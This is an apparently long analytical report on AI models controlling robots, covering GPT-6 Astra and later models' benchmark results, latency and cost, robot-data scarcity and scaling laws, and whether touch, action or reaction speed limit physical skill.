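On unfamiliar tasks, access to the policy made GPT-6 Astra worse. Overall, the combination had four more successes in 75 attempts than GPT-6 Astra alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination also failed at some tasks that π0.5 could do by itself. For example, π0.5 placed a mug in a coffee machine in three of five attempts, while GPT-6 Astra failed all five, with or without π0.5.

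GPT-6 Astra had the most trouble moving individual fingers. One test required a robot hand to keep turning a cylinder. A policy trained for this by reinforcement learning stayed close to the target angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for GPT-6 Astra. With a rectangular block, GPT-6 Astra never dropped the object but turned it too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and regrip while others hold on, but GPT-6 Astra tended to keep its existing grip.

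Success also depends on how closely the language model supervises the policy. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on the Chinese robotics industry's reaction to GPT-6 Astra, cites a comparison from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* The system succeeded 5.83% of the time when GPT-6 Astra only set intermediate goals for a VLA, as in the older division of labour, and 25.83% of the time when the model reviewed four candidate movements before each action. Neither method required new training data.

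### Other models and GPT-6.2 Astra

By October, other language models could also control a robot reasonably well. That month RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark unrelated to the real-robot project RoboColosseum, compared four language models using identical control software. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, which is practically a tie. The language models beat trained policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four did worse than a trained policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. RoboDojo showed the same split, although RoboColiseum used different tasks and tested models from three companies.

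RoboColiseum also removed parts of the control software to see which ones mattered. Without reports of how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average attempt took 58 minutes instead of 33. GPT-6 Astra fitted a block into a box in all four arrangements when it had a record of earlier turns, but in only two without it. Without the record, it could pick up the block but then repeated the same failed attempt to place it. In another task, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was instructed to use the handles.

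These results help explain why scores for the same model differ so much between studies. On RoboDojo's task of imitating a sorting sequence, GPT-6 Astra got a partial-credit score of 58.9 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and zero in Galbot's. Galbot made only five attempts, so some of the difference may be chance, but the software around the model probably accounts for part of it.

The clearest improvement since September is on Ember-0, a benchmark that the robotics company XDOF runs on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2%. According to 量子位, XDOF repeats each of the 16 tasks 30 times across six identical workstations, so a full test takes 480 attempts and fits into one day. People label the completed steps, missed grasps and collisions. With this many attempts, luck cannot explain the difference between the two models' scores.

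The largest improvement was in picking up bread with tongs, from 10% to 90%, which accounts for five of the 21.6 points. GPT-6.2 Astra also became the first model to tie a knot and to spread out a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Cloth and rope change shape with every touch, and the robots in Ember-0 have no sense of touch, so it was reasonable to suspect that language models could not do these tasks. XDOF expects models to saturate the benchmark soon.

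### Delay and cost

Nvidia measured an average of 18.56 seconds per decision when GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly, according to 数智前线. At that speed, the 100 turns of a RoboDojo attempt would take about half an hour. On Ember-0, the average delay fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the delay kept falling by a third every two months, it would reach a tenth of a second in about two years, but two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast.

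A language model can take far longer to compute a walking motion than a robot takes to perform it. Galbot had GPT-6 Astra describe the whole-body motion of a simulated humanoid, half a second at a time. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls of almost 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. None of the model's five attempts reached the goal. A trained motion generator, which plans in about 0.08 seconds, reached it in 13 seconds.

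Costs vary with the task but are high for household work. Toropov puts the cost of an attempt at about $5. In Nvidia's test, an attempt in which GPT-6 Astra reviewed the movements of a trained policy used about 11 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and cost $17.72. 数智前线 also reports that in one case, putting a pen into a pen holder with GPT-6 Astra took more than four hours and $55. By comparison, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) lists prices from $3 per hour for Dream-1, a specialized model.

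Having the language model supervise a policy does not solve this problem, because the model still has to inspect what the policy proposes. In Galbot's RoboDojo test, the combined system used 625 million tokens for 50 attempts, about 45% fewer than the 1.13 billion GPT-6 Astra used alone, although the policy supplied six of every seven steps.

A language model can avoid the delay by writing a program that controls the robot without further input from the model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write one that sent a new command every 0.05 seconds to two simulated hands at a piano. After 33 tries in about half an hour, the hands played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" slightly more accurately than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The program also played a C major scale well, but its accuracy fell by more than a third on a D major scale, which also needs black keys. Code written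 in advance suits situations that the model can foresee, but contact with loose objects is often hard to foresee.

### Will general models replace trained policies?

Some people in robotics expect general models to take over robot control completely. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movements. 数智前线 quotes Zhu Zheng, co-founder of the Chinese company 极佳视界 (GigaAI), who thinks language-model companies may well swallow firms like his and gives these firms one or two years. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, predicts that GPT-7 could solve the whole problem in 2027. Wang has less to lose than Zhu, because Unitree is best known for its robot bodies, which would sell better if anyone could buy a capable controller for them.

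Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that all benchmarks rose to about 99% overnight when his laboratory put GPT-6 Astra into its own robot software. The 22.48% score on RoboDojo shows that this is not true of benchmarks in general. It may be true of the benchmarks and software Fan's group uses, since GPT-6 Astra also reached 98% on Galbot's RoboLab tasks.

Sceptics mostly say the models are too slow. Zeyu Shen of Princeton told Williams that GPT-6 Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board, so a robot would need a small local model in case the internet connection fails. Chen Boyuan, founder of the company 逆矩阵科技, found that GPT-6 could take 40 minutes or more to pick up a cup and concluded that physical AI needs its own base model. 数智前线 cites a BMW plant's loading station, which has 37 seconds for each cycle. With the delay Nvidia measured,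 GPT-6 Astra could make only two decisions in that time.

In an informal survey of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference, about a third agreed that robotics research was over. The largest group regarded general models as a useful tool.

The sceptics are right about GPT-6 Astra as it was in September, but some of their arguments depend on weaknesses that are shrinking. Delay fell by a third in one release, and tasks involving knots and T-shirts went from impossible to possible. The need for a local model seems more likely to last, but it doesn't protect the companies that train such models, because a language-model company could also train a small, fast one.

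Trained policies are also improving quickly. Williams wrote on 1 October that GPT-6 Astra had led RoboDojo only briefly. By December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview, a world action model from the Chinese company Manifold AI, led the simulated board with 36.05%. The best trained policy's odds of success had grown by a factor of about 2.4 in under three months. The article gives no RoboDojo score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do better.

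WorldScape succeeded in 62.2% of the memory tasks. If the average still gives the five categories equal weight, WorldScape must average about 29.5% on the other four, compared with 18.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for DM0.5, so memory alone does not explain its lead. It can learn a new task from one human demonstration without changing its weights, which until recently seemed to be an advantage of language models. Manifold AI says a faster version computes each short series of movements in under 40 milliseconds on one graphics card, but 环球网 does not report how often that version succeeds. It also gives no result for the open-ended tasks, where GPT-6 Astra led every trained policy by almost 27 points in September. A trained policy that caught up on those tasks would weaken the case for general models far more than a higher average does.

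## Does scarce data explain the slow pace?

Language models learned from the enormous amount of text that people had already put on the internet. A robot policy needs records that pair what the cameras saw with how the robot moved, and ideally with the forces at the gripper. Hardly any such records existed until researchers began to make them. Experiments show that robots do better when they have more of this data, so scarcity probably explains much of the slow progress in manipulation. It explains less of the slow progress on spatial questions, where training data is easy to produce. OpenAI and its competitors have not disclosed what they trained their models on, so we can't tell whether more data explains the jump of autumn 2026.

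### The size of the gap

The best-known estimate of the data gap comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large multimodal model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time was about one year long.

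A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and a token is about three quarters of a word, it trains on 11.25 trillion words. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read them. Watching 500,000 hours of robot data at the same schedule would take 57 years. On these figures, the gap is a factor of about 1,600.

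Goldberg warned that at 2025 collection rates, it would take 100,000 years to build a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he explained that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. But collection rates can rise quickly. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that in November 2025 the robotics company Generalist already had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours.

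A more basic objection is that an hour of reading and an hour of robot data are not equal units. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens. Toyota Research Institute's policies describe each movement with 20 numbers, ten times a second, which makes 720,000 numbers an hour. At that rate, 500,000 hours contain 360 billion numbers, and the gap to 15 trillion tokens shrinks from 1,600-fold to about 40-fold, even without counting the camera images. But a robot's position hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so most of those numbers add little information. The right way to convert between robot data and text is unknown, and neither ratio measures how much data a capable robot needs.

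Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because the problem is more complex. *具身智能，变天了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports a common view in the industry that robot models need around 100 million hours of data to reach the level that GPT-3.5 reached in language. That is 200 times 500,000 hours, but no experiment has tested the estimate.

### What more demonstrations buy

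Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tests whether data from other tasks helps a robot learn a new one. The team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained them further on one task and compared them with policies trained only on that task. The people running the real-robot trials did not know which policy they were testing. They tried the policies in random order and used a reference image to put the objects in the same places each time.

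The results cover 1,800 attempts on real robots. On five difficult new tasks, including fitting a bicycle rotor and slicing an apple, pretraining significantly raised the success rate on two and the partial-credit score on four. It most clearly reduced the data needed for setting a breakfast table. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), the team's published trial records, lists 229 demonstrations of this task. A pretrained policy given only 15% of them, or about 34, got a higher partial-credit score than a policy trained from scratch on all 229.

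The team also used simulation to test policies pretrained on a quarter of its own tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus public data from other robots. When the policies had few demonstrations of the new task, each increase in pretraining raised the partial-credit score. The team didn't fit a curve to the results, so the experiment can't be used to predict how much data a given score would require.

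Pretraining mostly made new tasks easier to teach. Before it was trained further on an individual task, the pretrained policy did no better overall than policies trained from scratch, and it did worse on real robots under normal conditions. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have contributed to these results.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of their variety. The researchers used handheld grippers to record tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 settings with a different object in each. They tested the trained policies only in new settings with new objects. In total, they collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 robot trials.

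The score was partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Its distance from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β × N^(−a)

N is the number of pairs of settings and objects, and β and a are constants fitted to each task. Every doubling of N therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. For the mouse task, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they had collected. They fitted the curve to only six points, so a prediction that far beyond the data is uncertain.

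More demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. In the largest experiment, scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had more than 6,400. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts, depending on the task. Four people collected all the data for two of the four tasks in one afternoon.

Data for one short task is therefore easy to get. Covering thousands of tasks is harder, and the study did not attempt it. More data alone may help little with this, as the example of Ambi Robotics shows. According to Goldberg, its machines have recorded 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. The packages vary, but the task and the surroundings hardly change. The company has also used what it learned for stacking packages, but the recordings would contain little about folding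 laundry.

Scarce data explains the results on BEHAVIOR less well. BEHAVIOR provides four times as many demonstrations per task as LIBERO, yet success rates are far lower. On its 50 older tasks, the best available success rate more than tripled in a year, although the number of demonstrations per task did not change. Demonstrations of the 50 new tasks and the video used to train Cosmos 3 may have helped. But the design of the policies must also have mattered, because the 2025 winners improved much less when they trained their old policy on the larger dataset.

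Gaps in the recordings can matter more than their length. The recordings lacked examples of failed grasps, and the 2025 winners made up for this without new recordings by using a rule that reopened the gripper.

### Half a million hours without robots

Generalist has tested pretraining at a much larger scale than Toyota. It pretrained versions of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of data, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining reduced the error on all 16. The company fitted this formula to the results:

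L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants for the task. The benefit of more data depends heavily on α. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling of the data would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that prediction error often did not match performance in real trials, so a lower error does not guarantee a better robot. Generalist therefore also ran blind comparisons on real robots, where more pretraining raised the average success rate. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, combined the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

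Model size also limited the gains from more data. GEN-0 versions with one billion parameters stopped benefiting from additional data, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving. A company that collected more data but kept a small model might wrongly conclude that more data no longer helps.

Generalist reported much higher success rates for GEN-1, released in April 2026. The comparison covers three tasks, and each GEN-1 result needed about an hour of robot data.

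| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Compared with no pretraining, GEN-0's pretraining multiplied the average odds of success by almost eight. The odds rose another 56-fold from GEN-0 to GEN-1, while the amount of data only about doubled. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, which probably account for most of the second gain. The company chose the tasks and says that not all the others it has tried reach 99%.

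Pretraining for both models used no robots. People wore inexpensive recording devices while they worked, so Generalist could collect data in homes and factories without installing robots. This avoids the teleoperation bottleneck Goldberg described, but an hour of work still produces only an hour of data.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported in August 2026 that the model's error was still falling after eight months of pretraining. The company had also changed the model's design during that time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. Given one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten short tasks, without any change to its weights. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded in 83%. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra did not benefit from a demonstration on RoboDojo.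 Large amounts of movement data may teach a model how to use a demonstration, but the tasks and robots in the two tests were too different to establish this.

### Spatial questions are cheaper to make

A program can generate training data for spatial questions from 3D scans, without a robot. Most of the VSI-Bench questions were made this way. The SenseNova-SI team did this on a large scale. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* describes a training set of 8.5 million questions and answers, about 4 million from existing sources and 4.5 million new. Training took about three days on 128 processors.

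The team kept the original models' design, which makes the effect of the data easier to see. With this training, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 model's score rose from 42.1 to 68.8 on VSI-Bench, where people score 79.2, and from 41.5% to 85.7% on MindCube, the perspective-taking test. A two-billion-parameter version got the same training but gained only 4.3 points on MindCube, so model size also mattered.

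The gains were largest on MindCube, which comes with a separate set of training questions that the team used. InternVL3 gained only 6.6 points on SITE, which draws on more than 30 datasets, and lost 4.3 points on EmbSpatial, which tests where objects are relative to each other in a robot's view. Shortcuts also explain part of the MindCube score, because the trained model still got 52.5% without seeing any images, when guessing would give 33%. But it scored another 33 points with the images, so it had learned to use them.

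A separate experiment found some evidence of a broader skill. The team trained a model only to match a person's own view of an activity with the view from an outside camera. The model also improved at finding paths through mazes, a task that looks different but requires imagining a sequence of viewpoints.

The improvement slowed as the training set grew. The team did not fit a formula to this trend, but concluded that more data alone was unlikely to bring models to human level. This is evidence that scarce data does not fully explain the slow progress on spatial reasoning. If a research team could generate millions of questions and train on them in three days, the largest companies could have too, yet GPT-6 Astra was only slightly better than GPT-5 on the *Ropedia Xperience 2* questions. Those companies may have had other priorities, but then the cause would be a lack of effort rather than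 data.

Self-driving is another case that scarce data does not easily explain. A car can record its camera images together with the driver's steering and braking, a kind of paired data that robot arms lack. Goldberg notes that Waymo's taxis collect vast amounts of data as they work. Yet METR estimated that Tesla's system was improving far more slowly than models were on text tasks. The cause may be the extreme reliability that driving requires, but a large supply of data does not guarantee fast progress.

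### Simulation, video and synthetic data

Simulation can replace real data when the simulator gets the relevant physics right. An agent trained with DD-PPO learned to navigate from the equivalent of 80 years of simulated practice. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy in simulation on about 1,000 legged robot designs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Manipulation is harder to simulate because the result depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact point of contact. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

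Simulated data can still show a robot what to do. Generalist gave GEN-1.5 a demonstration recorded in a simulator, and a real robot then performed the task, even though the model's pretraining had included no simulated data. The demonstration only had to convey the goal and the general motion, because the model had already learned real physics.

Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but a flat image does not record how hard a hand grips or exactly where it is in space. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at Toyota Research Institute, tested how much of this missing information other kinds of data could supply. They trained 89 policies with about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation data and 50 million image-language samples. Only 523 of those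 hours came from the robot they wanted to control. They tested the policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts.

Researchers used human video to train a robot policy in two ways. In one, GPT-5 described what the hands were doing at each moment, and the policy learned to produce the same descriptions. In the other, software compressed the movement between frames into a short code, which the policy learned to predict. The descriptions helped the policy handle new tasks, changed surroundings and unfamiliar objects. The movement codes helped only when the policy had little robot data, and the benefit shrank as the robot data grew.

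Data from other robots and general questions about images also helped. Combining all the useful sources raised the success rate on new simulated tasks to 72.6%, a 36.4% improvement over training on the target robot's data alone. But none of the sources made a significant difference on tasks the robot had already practised. They seem to help a robot understand what to do more than they improve its movements, so they are only a partial substitute for recordings of movement.

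NVIDIA reports a similar benefit for GR00T N1.5. Its success rate with unfamiliar objects rose from 15% to 55% after training that included videos of people handling those objects. NVIDIA also trained the model on synthetic robot data for 12 kinds of action that its teleoperated demonstrations did not cover, and reports some success on those actions. If synthetic data comes from a video generator, the robot may learn the generator's mistakes.

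Data from the wearable devices behind GEN-1 is a much better substitute for robot data than ordinary video is, probably because the devices record movement directly. The scarce data that robots need is therefore precise records of hands or grippers handling many different things, which people can make without a robot present.

### What went into GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra outperformed the trained policies on RoboDojo, although the testers gave it no robot training. If OpenAI also used little robot data, this would be strong evidence against scarce data as the explanation for the slow pace, because general knowledge and reasoning would have replaced the missing demonstrations. If OpenAI used millions of hours of robot data, the result would support that explanation. OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general a description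 to show how much robot data it used.

Playground infers from indirect evidence that the leading companies now train their models for robot use. Better vision or spatial reasoning could also explain why the newest leading models control robots better than their coding scores predict, and a company could improve either without buying robot data.

According to a survey by the investment bank Nomura, cited by Huxiu, OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of embodied data (recordings of physical activity used to train robots) between September 2025 and August or September 2026, around 70% of the American supply. Huxiu does not say how Nomura arrived at the number. Huxiu also says that the whole industry has only on the order of a million hours of cleaned, usable data. Both figures could be right if most of what OpenAI bought was raw, but then the 10 million hours would be much less useful than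 they seem.

The purchase itself is plausible. Huxiu reports a list price of 300 yuan for an hour of first-person recording, so 10 million hours would cost about 3 billion yuan, and some buyers had pushed the price down to a few tens of yuan an hour. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was building a robotics team. A data supplier told Huxiu that developers of general models had only asked about prices before GPT-6 Astra came out, but had since begun placing orders. The supplier has first-hand knowledge of demand, but is anonymous and benefits if business seems to be booming.

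Huxiu goes further and states that the purchased data gave GPT-6 Astra its robot skills, but it offers no evidence for this. OpenAI released the model in early September, so it could hardly have used the last of the data in it. The model's skills at the time also cast doubt on the claim. It was good at open-ended instructions and poor at precise movement, as one would expect from a model with broad knowledge and little practice. GPT-6.2 Astra, which learned to tie knots and spread out T-shirts two months later, is more likely to have benefited from the purchases, but OpenAI has not said whether it trained that model on the data.

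## Does the lack of a body explain the slow pace?

People who say that AI models struggle with the physical world because they have no body may mean that the models have never acted in it, cannot feel touch and force, or react too slowly. Researchers can test each of these explanations separately. Models have learned a good deal about objects and movement from recordings alone, so the strong claim that they must act in the world to learn about it looks weak. The claims about touch and reaction time hold up better, but only for some tasks.

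### Moravec's paradox

The idea that physical skills are especially hard for machines is older than language models. In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers already did well at mathematics, chess and IQ tests. According to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, he added that they lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility." This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. As an example, Epoch AI notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

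Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than to improve formal reasoning. The older abilities should therefore be more refined and harder to reproduce in a machine, even though people use them without effort.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox empirically and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. This selection alone could produce the pattern, because if researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hopeless for both, the remaining tasks will be easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan also calls the evolutionary explanation highly dubious and warns that this way of thinking has given people false comfort about robotics.

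The results of 2026 support Narayanan's warning. Moravec's paradox describes GPT-6 Astra's level fairly well, since the model could solve equations on RoboDojo but could not insert tubes into a rack. But the evolutionary age of a skill is fixed, so it cannot explain why the leading robot controllers improved slowly for a year and then very quickly for three months. The evolutionary argument also does not imply that a machine needs a body, and the software that learned to mark cats did so without one.

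### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known experiment on whether perception requires action dates from 1963. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked freely while a mechanism carried the other along with it, so both had equivalent visual experience. The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked distinguished the drop from the shallow side, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so.

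In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether being carried had simply made the kittens reluctant to move. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The same kittens passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second, which a general reluctance to move cannot explain.

But other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave some carried kittens toy cars to watch, and found that kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings did learn to distinguish depth. Boredom may therefore have held back the carried kittens in 1963 more than not walking did.

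The carousel experiment is also weak evidence about how much a learner can get from watching for much longer. Three hours a day for eight weeks is 168 hours, and an AI model can train on thousands of times as much video.

Held's experiments with people give a better idea of what acting might contribute. People wearing prisms that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift when they walked around, but not when they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone else pushed it or they steered it themselves. They apparently had to learn how their own steps changed what they saw, and they took no steps in the wheelchair. Some later studies did find adaptation without active movement, so whether it is needed is not settled.

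### What a million hours of video leaves out

A recording of a robot can pair each movement with the resulting change in the camera image, which is the information the wheelchair ride lacked. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this information a model needs. They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. They then added a second part and trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of a teleoperated robot arm. The training used no information about the arm's task or whether it had succeeded.

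The second part predicts how a movement will change the scene. To use it, the researchers supply a picture of the desired result. The software tries out many sequences of movements in the model and looks for the one that minimizes

distance = |predicted representation after the movements − representation of the goal picture|

The arm makes only the first movement in the sequence. The camera then takes a new picture and the planning starts again, so a small error in one prediction does not ruin the whole attempt.

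Assran and colleagues ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. In three reaching tests, the gripper got within 4 cm of its target. When also given pictures of the intermediate stages, the system could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. It had ten attempts at each of these tasks, so its success rates have wide margins of error.

This counts against the claim that a model has to act to learn, since people chose all the movements in the training data. But the model couldn't learn to control the arm from video alone. It also needed some recordings of commands and their effects, though only about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video.

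Watching video has not produced a human level of understanding either. V-JEPA 2 scored only slightly above chance on IntPhys 2. When connected to a language model, it got 44.5% of the video pairs in MVPBench right, compared with 92.9% for people. More video might close that gap, or closing it might take experience of acting, and these scores don't show which.

GPT-6 Astra also benefited from records of movements it had not made. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) added these demonstrations to the model's input on five LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 50 attempts under each condition.

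| Demonstration supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Video frames | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Video frames and recorded movements | 82% |
| Video frames, recorded movements and written steps | 86% |

In one task, the arm had to put a mug in a microwave. Without a demonstration, GPT-6 Astra kept trying to grasp from above, where the microwave door blocked the arm. When given the recorded movements from a demonstration, it turned the gripper and completed the task. On RoboDojo, however, a demonstration that included gripper positions did not help.

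Experience with a particular body seems to matter more when the body is complicated. On a simulated humanoid with many-jointed hands, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the trained policy OpenWAM-α. Trained policies get this experience from demonstrations, so they too can learn without choosing their own movements.

### Practice and notes

A language model can also practise on a robot without any change to its weights. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test of November 2026, each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, which changed the room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody to play or the shelf to reach.

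GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. No attempt at walking failed, but nearly every attempt at loading the dishwasher did, and no model finished an attempt with even one piece of laundry in the washing machine. All these attempts came after practice, so the 61 successes alone do not show how many depended on it. The laundry result shows that five attempts were too few to learn that task.

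Anthropic's tests from July 2026 measure the effect of practice more directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models plan a complete walk for a robot dog through an L-shaped hallway, using a map and no camera. Models generally struggled without practice and improved after a few runs on the same course. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one run. On a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

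Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands and had not become general planners. Acting gave the models useful information about one hallway but did not improve their understanding of space.

### Touch and depth

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots cannot learn to use their hands well from video. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them while keeping the information that people need. Engineers have no comparable technology for touch. A video of hands at work leaves out most of the forces, so a robot trained on it lacks much of the information that guided the person.

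A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks cites two films in which someone takes a match from a box and lights it. The person took seven seconds with normal fingertips, but fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long when the fingertips were anaesthetized.

Touch made the job much easier, but the person still lit the match without feeling in the fingertips. However, they could feel forces in the rest of the hand and had a lifetime of practice with normal fingers, so a robot that has never had a sense of touch is in a worse position. Brooks also has a stake in the argument, because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it does not build humanoids.

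Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, tested a similar belief by publishing 15 household challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025. He expected some of them to require a sense of force. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence used only cameras to complete 11 of them within months, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. A camera close to the fingers shows how their rubber and the object deform, which lets the robot infer the force.

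This is good evidence that robots need a separate sense of touch less often than Holson and Brooks thought, but it isn't evidence that they are reliable. Holson warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much touch helps GPT-6 Astra. They used five simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, from a benchmark designed for touch sensors, with 100 attempts under each condition.

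| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch alone | 16% |
| Camera images and pictures from the touch sensors | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as numbers | 50% |
| All three | 48% |

Going from 14% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by about six, so missing touch was a serious handicap on these tasks. The format of the touch data also mattered, as GPT-6 Astra did much better with a few numbers than with pictures from the sensors. When inserting an HDMI plug, it interpreted a rise in vertical force as a sign that something was blocking the plug, and it corrected the position before pushing again. A model can evidently reason about touch from numbers, even if it then fails half of its attempts.

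The evidence on depth is weaker. On four LIBERO-Plus tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 47.5% to 67.5% when it was given a map of exact distances, but the difference is only eight successes in 40 attempts and could be luck. When the model estimated distances from the images, its average error in three examples was between 2 and 4 cm. That may be accurate enough to reach a drawer handle but not to fit a plug into a socket.

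Berman and colleagues found that depth maps hardly helped the models they tested. It helped far more to give the models a pointer they could place on the image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. At least part of the problem is therefore a lack of exact measurements, which a cheap sensor or ordinary software can supply.

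### Why seconds are too slow

Balancing a legged robot in real time requires about 83 commands per second, according to Berman and colleagues. Without extended reasoning, the language models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 per second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

A simple calculation shows why such a delay is fatal. Treat a standing robot as a weight on top of a pole that can tip over at the bottom. For small angles,

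tilt after t seconds = starting tilt × cosh(t / √(L/g))

where L is the height of the weight, g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. If the weight is one metre up, √(L/g) is about 0.32 seconds. A tilt of 1° then grows to about 11° in one second, and the pole hits the floor in less than two. The next command arrives after the robot has fallen.

Catching fails for a similar reason. A ball thrown across a room is in the air for about a second, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed about ten seconds per decision on Ember-0, so the ball would land well before the model chose an action. A bowl on a table stays where it is, so the same delay slows bowl stacking but need not make it fail.

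However, slow reactions cannot explain poor scores in a simulation that pauses for the model. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator between commands, yet no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Models also nearly always failed when they directly controlled an arm fixed in place, which needs no balance.

Models can also avoid the delay by writing control programs, as GPT-6 Astra did for the piano. Several models wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for almost two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Anthropic and Andon Labs had models write software for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. Claude Fable 5's program followed the person more closely than one Andon Labs had developed with the help of coding agents.

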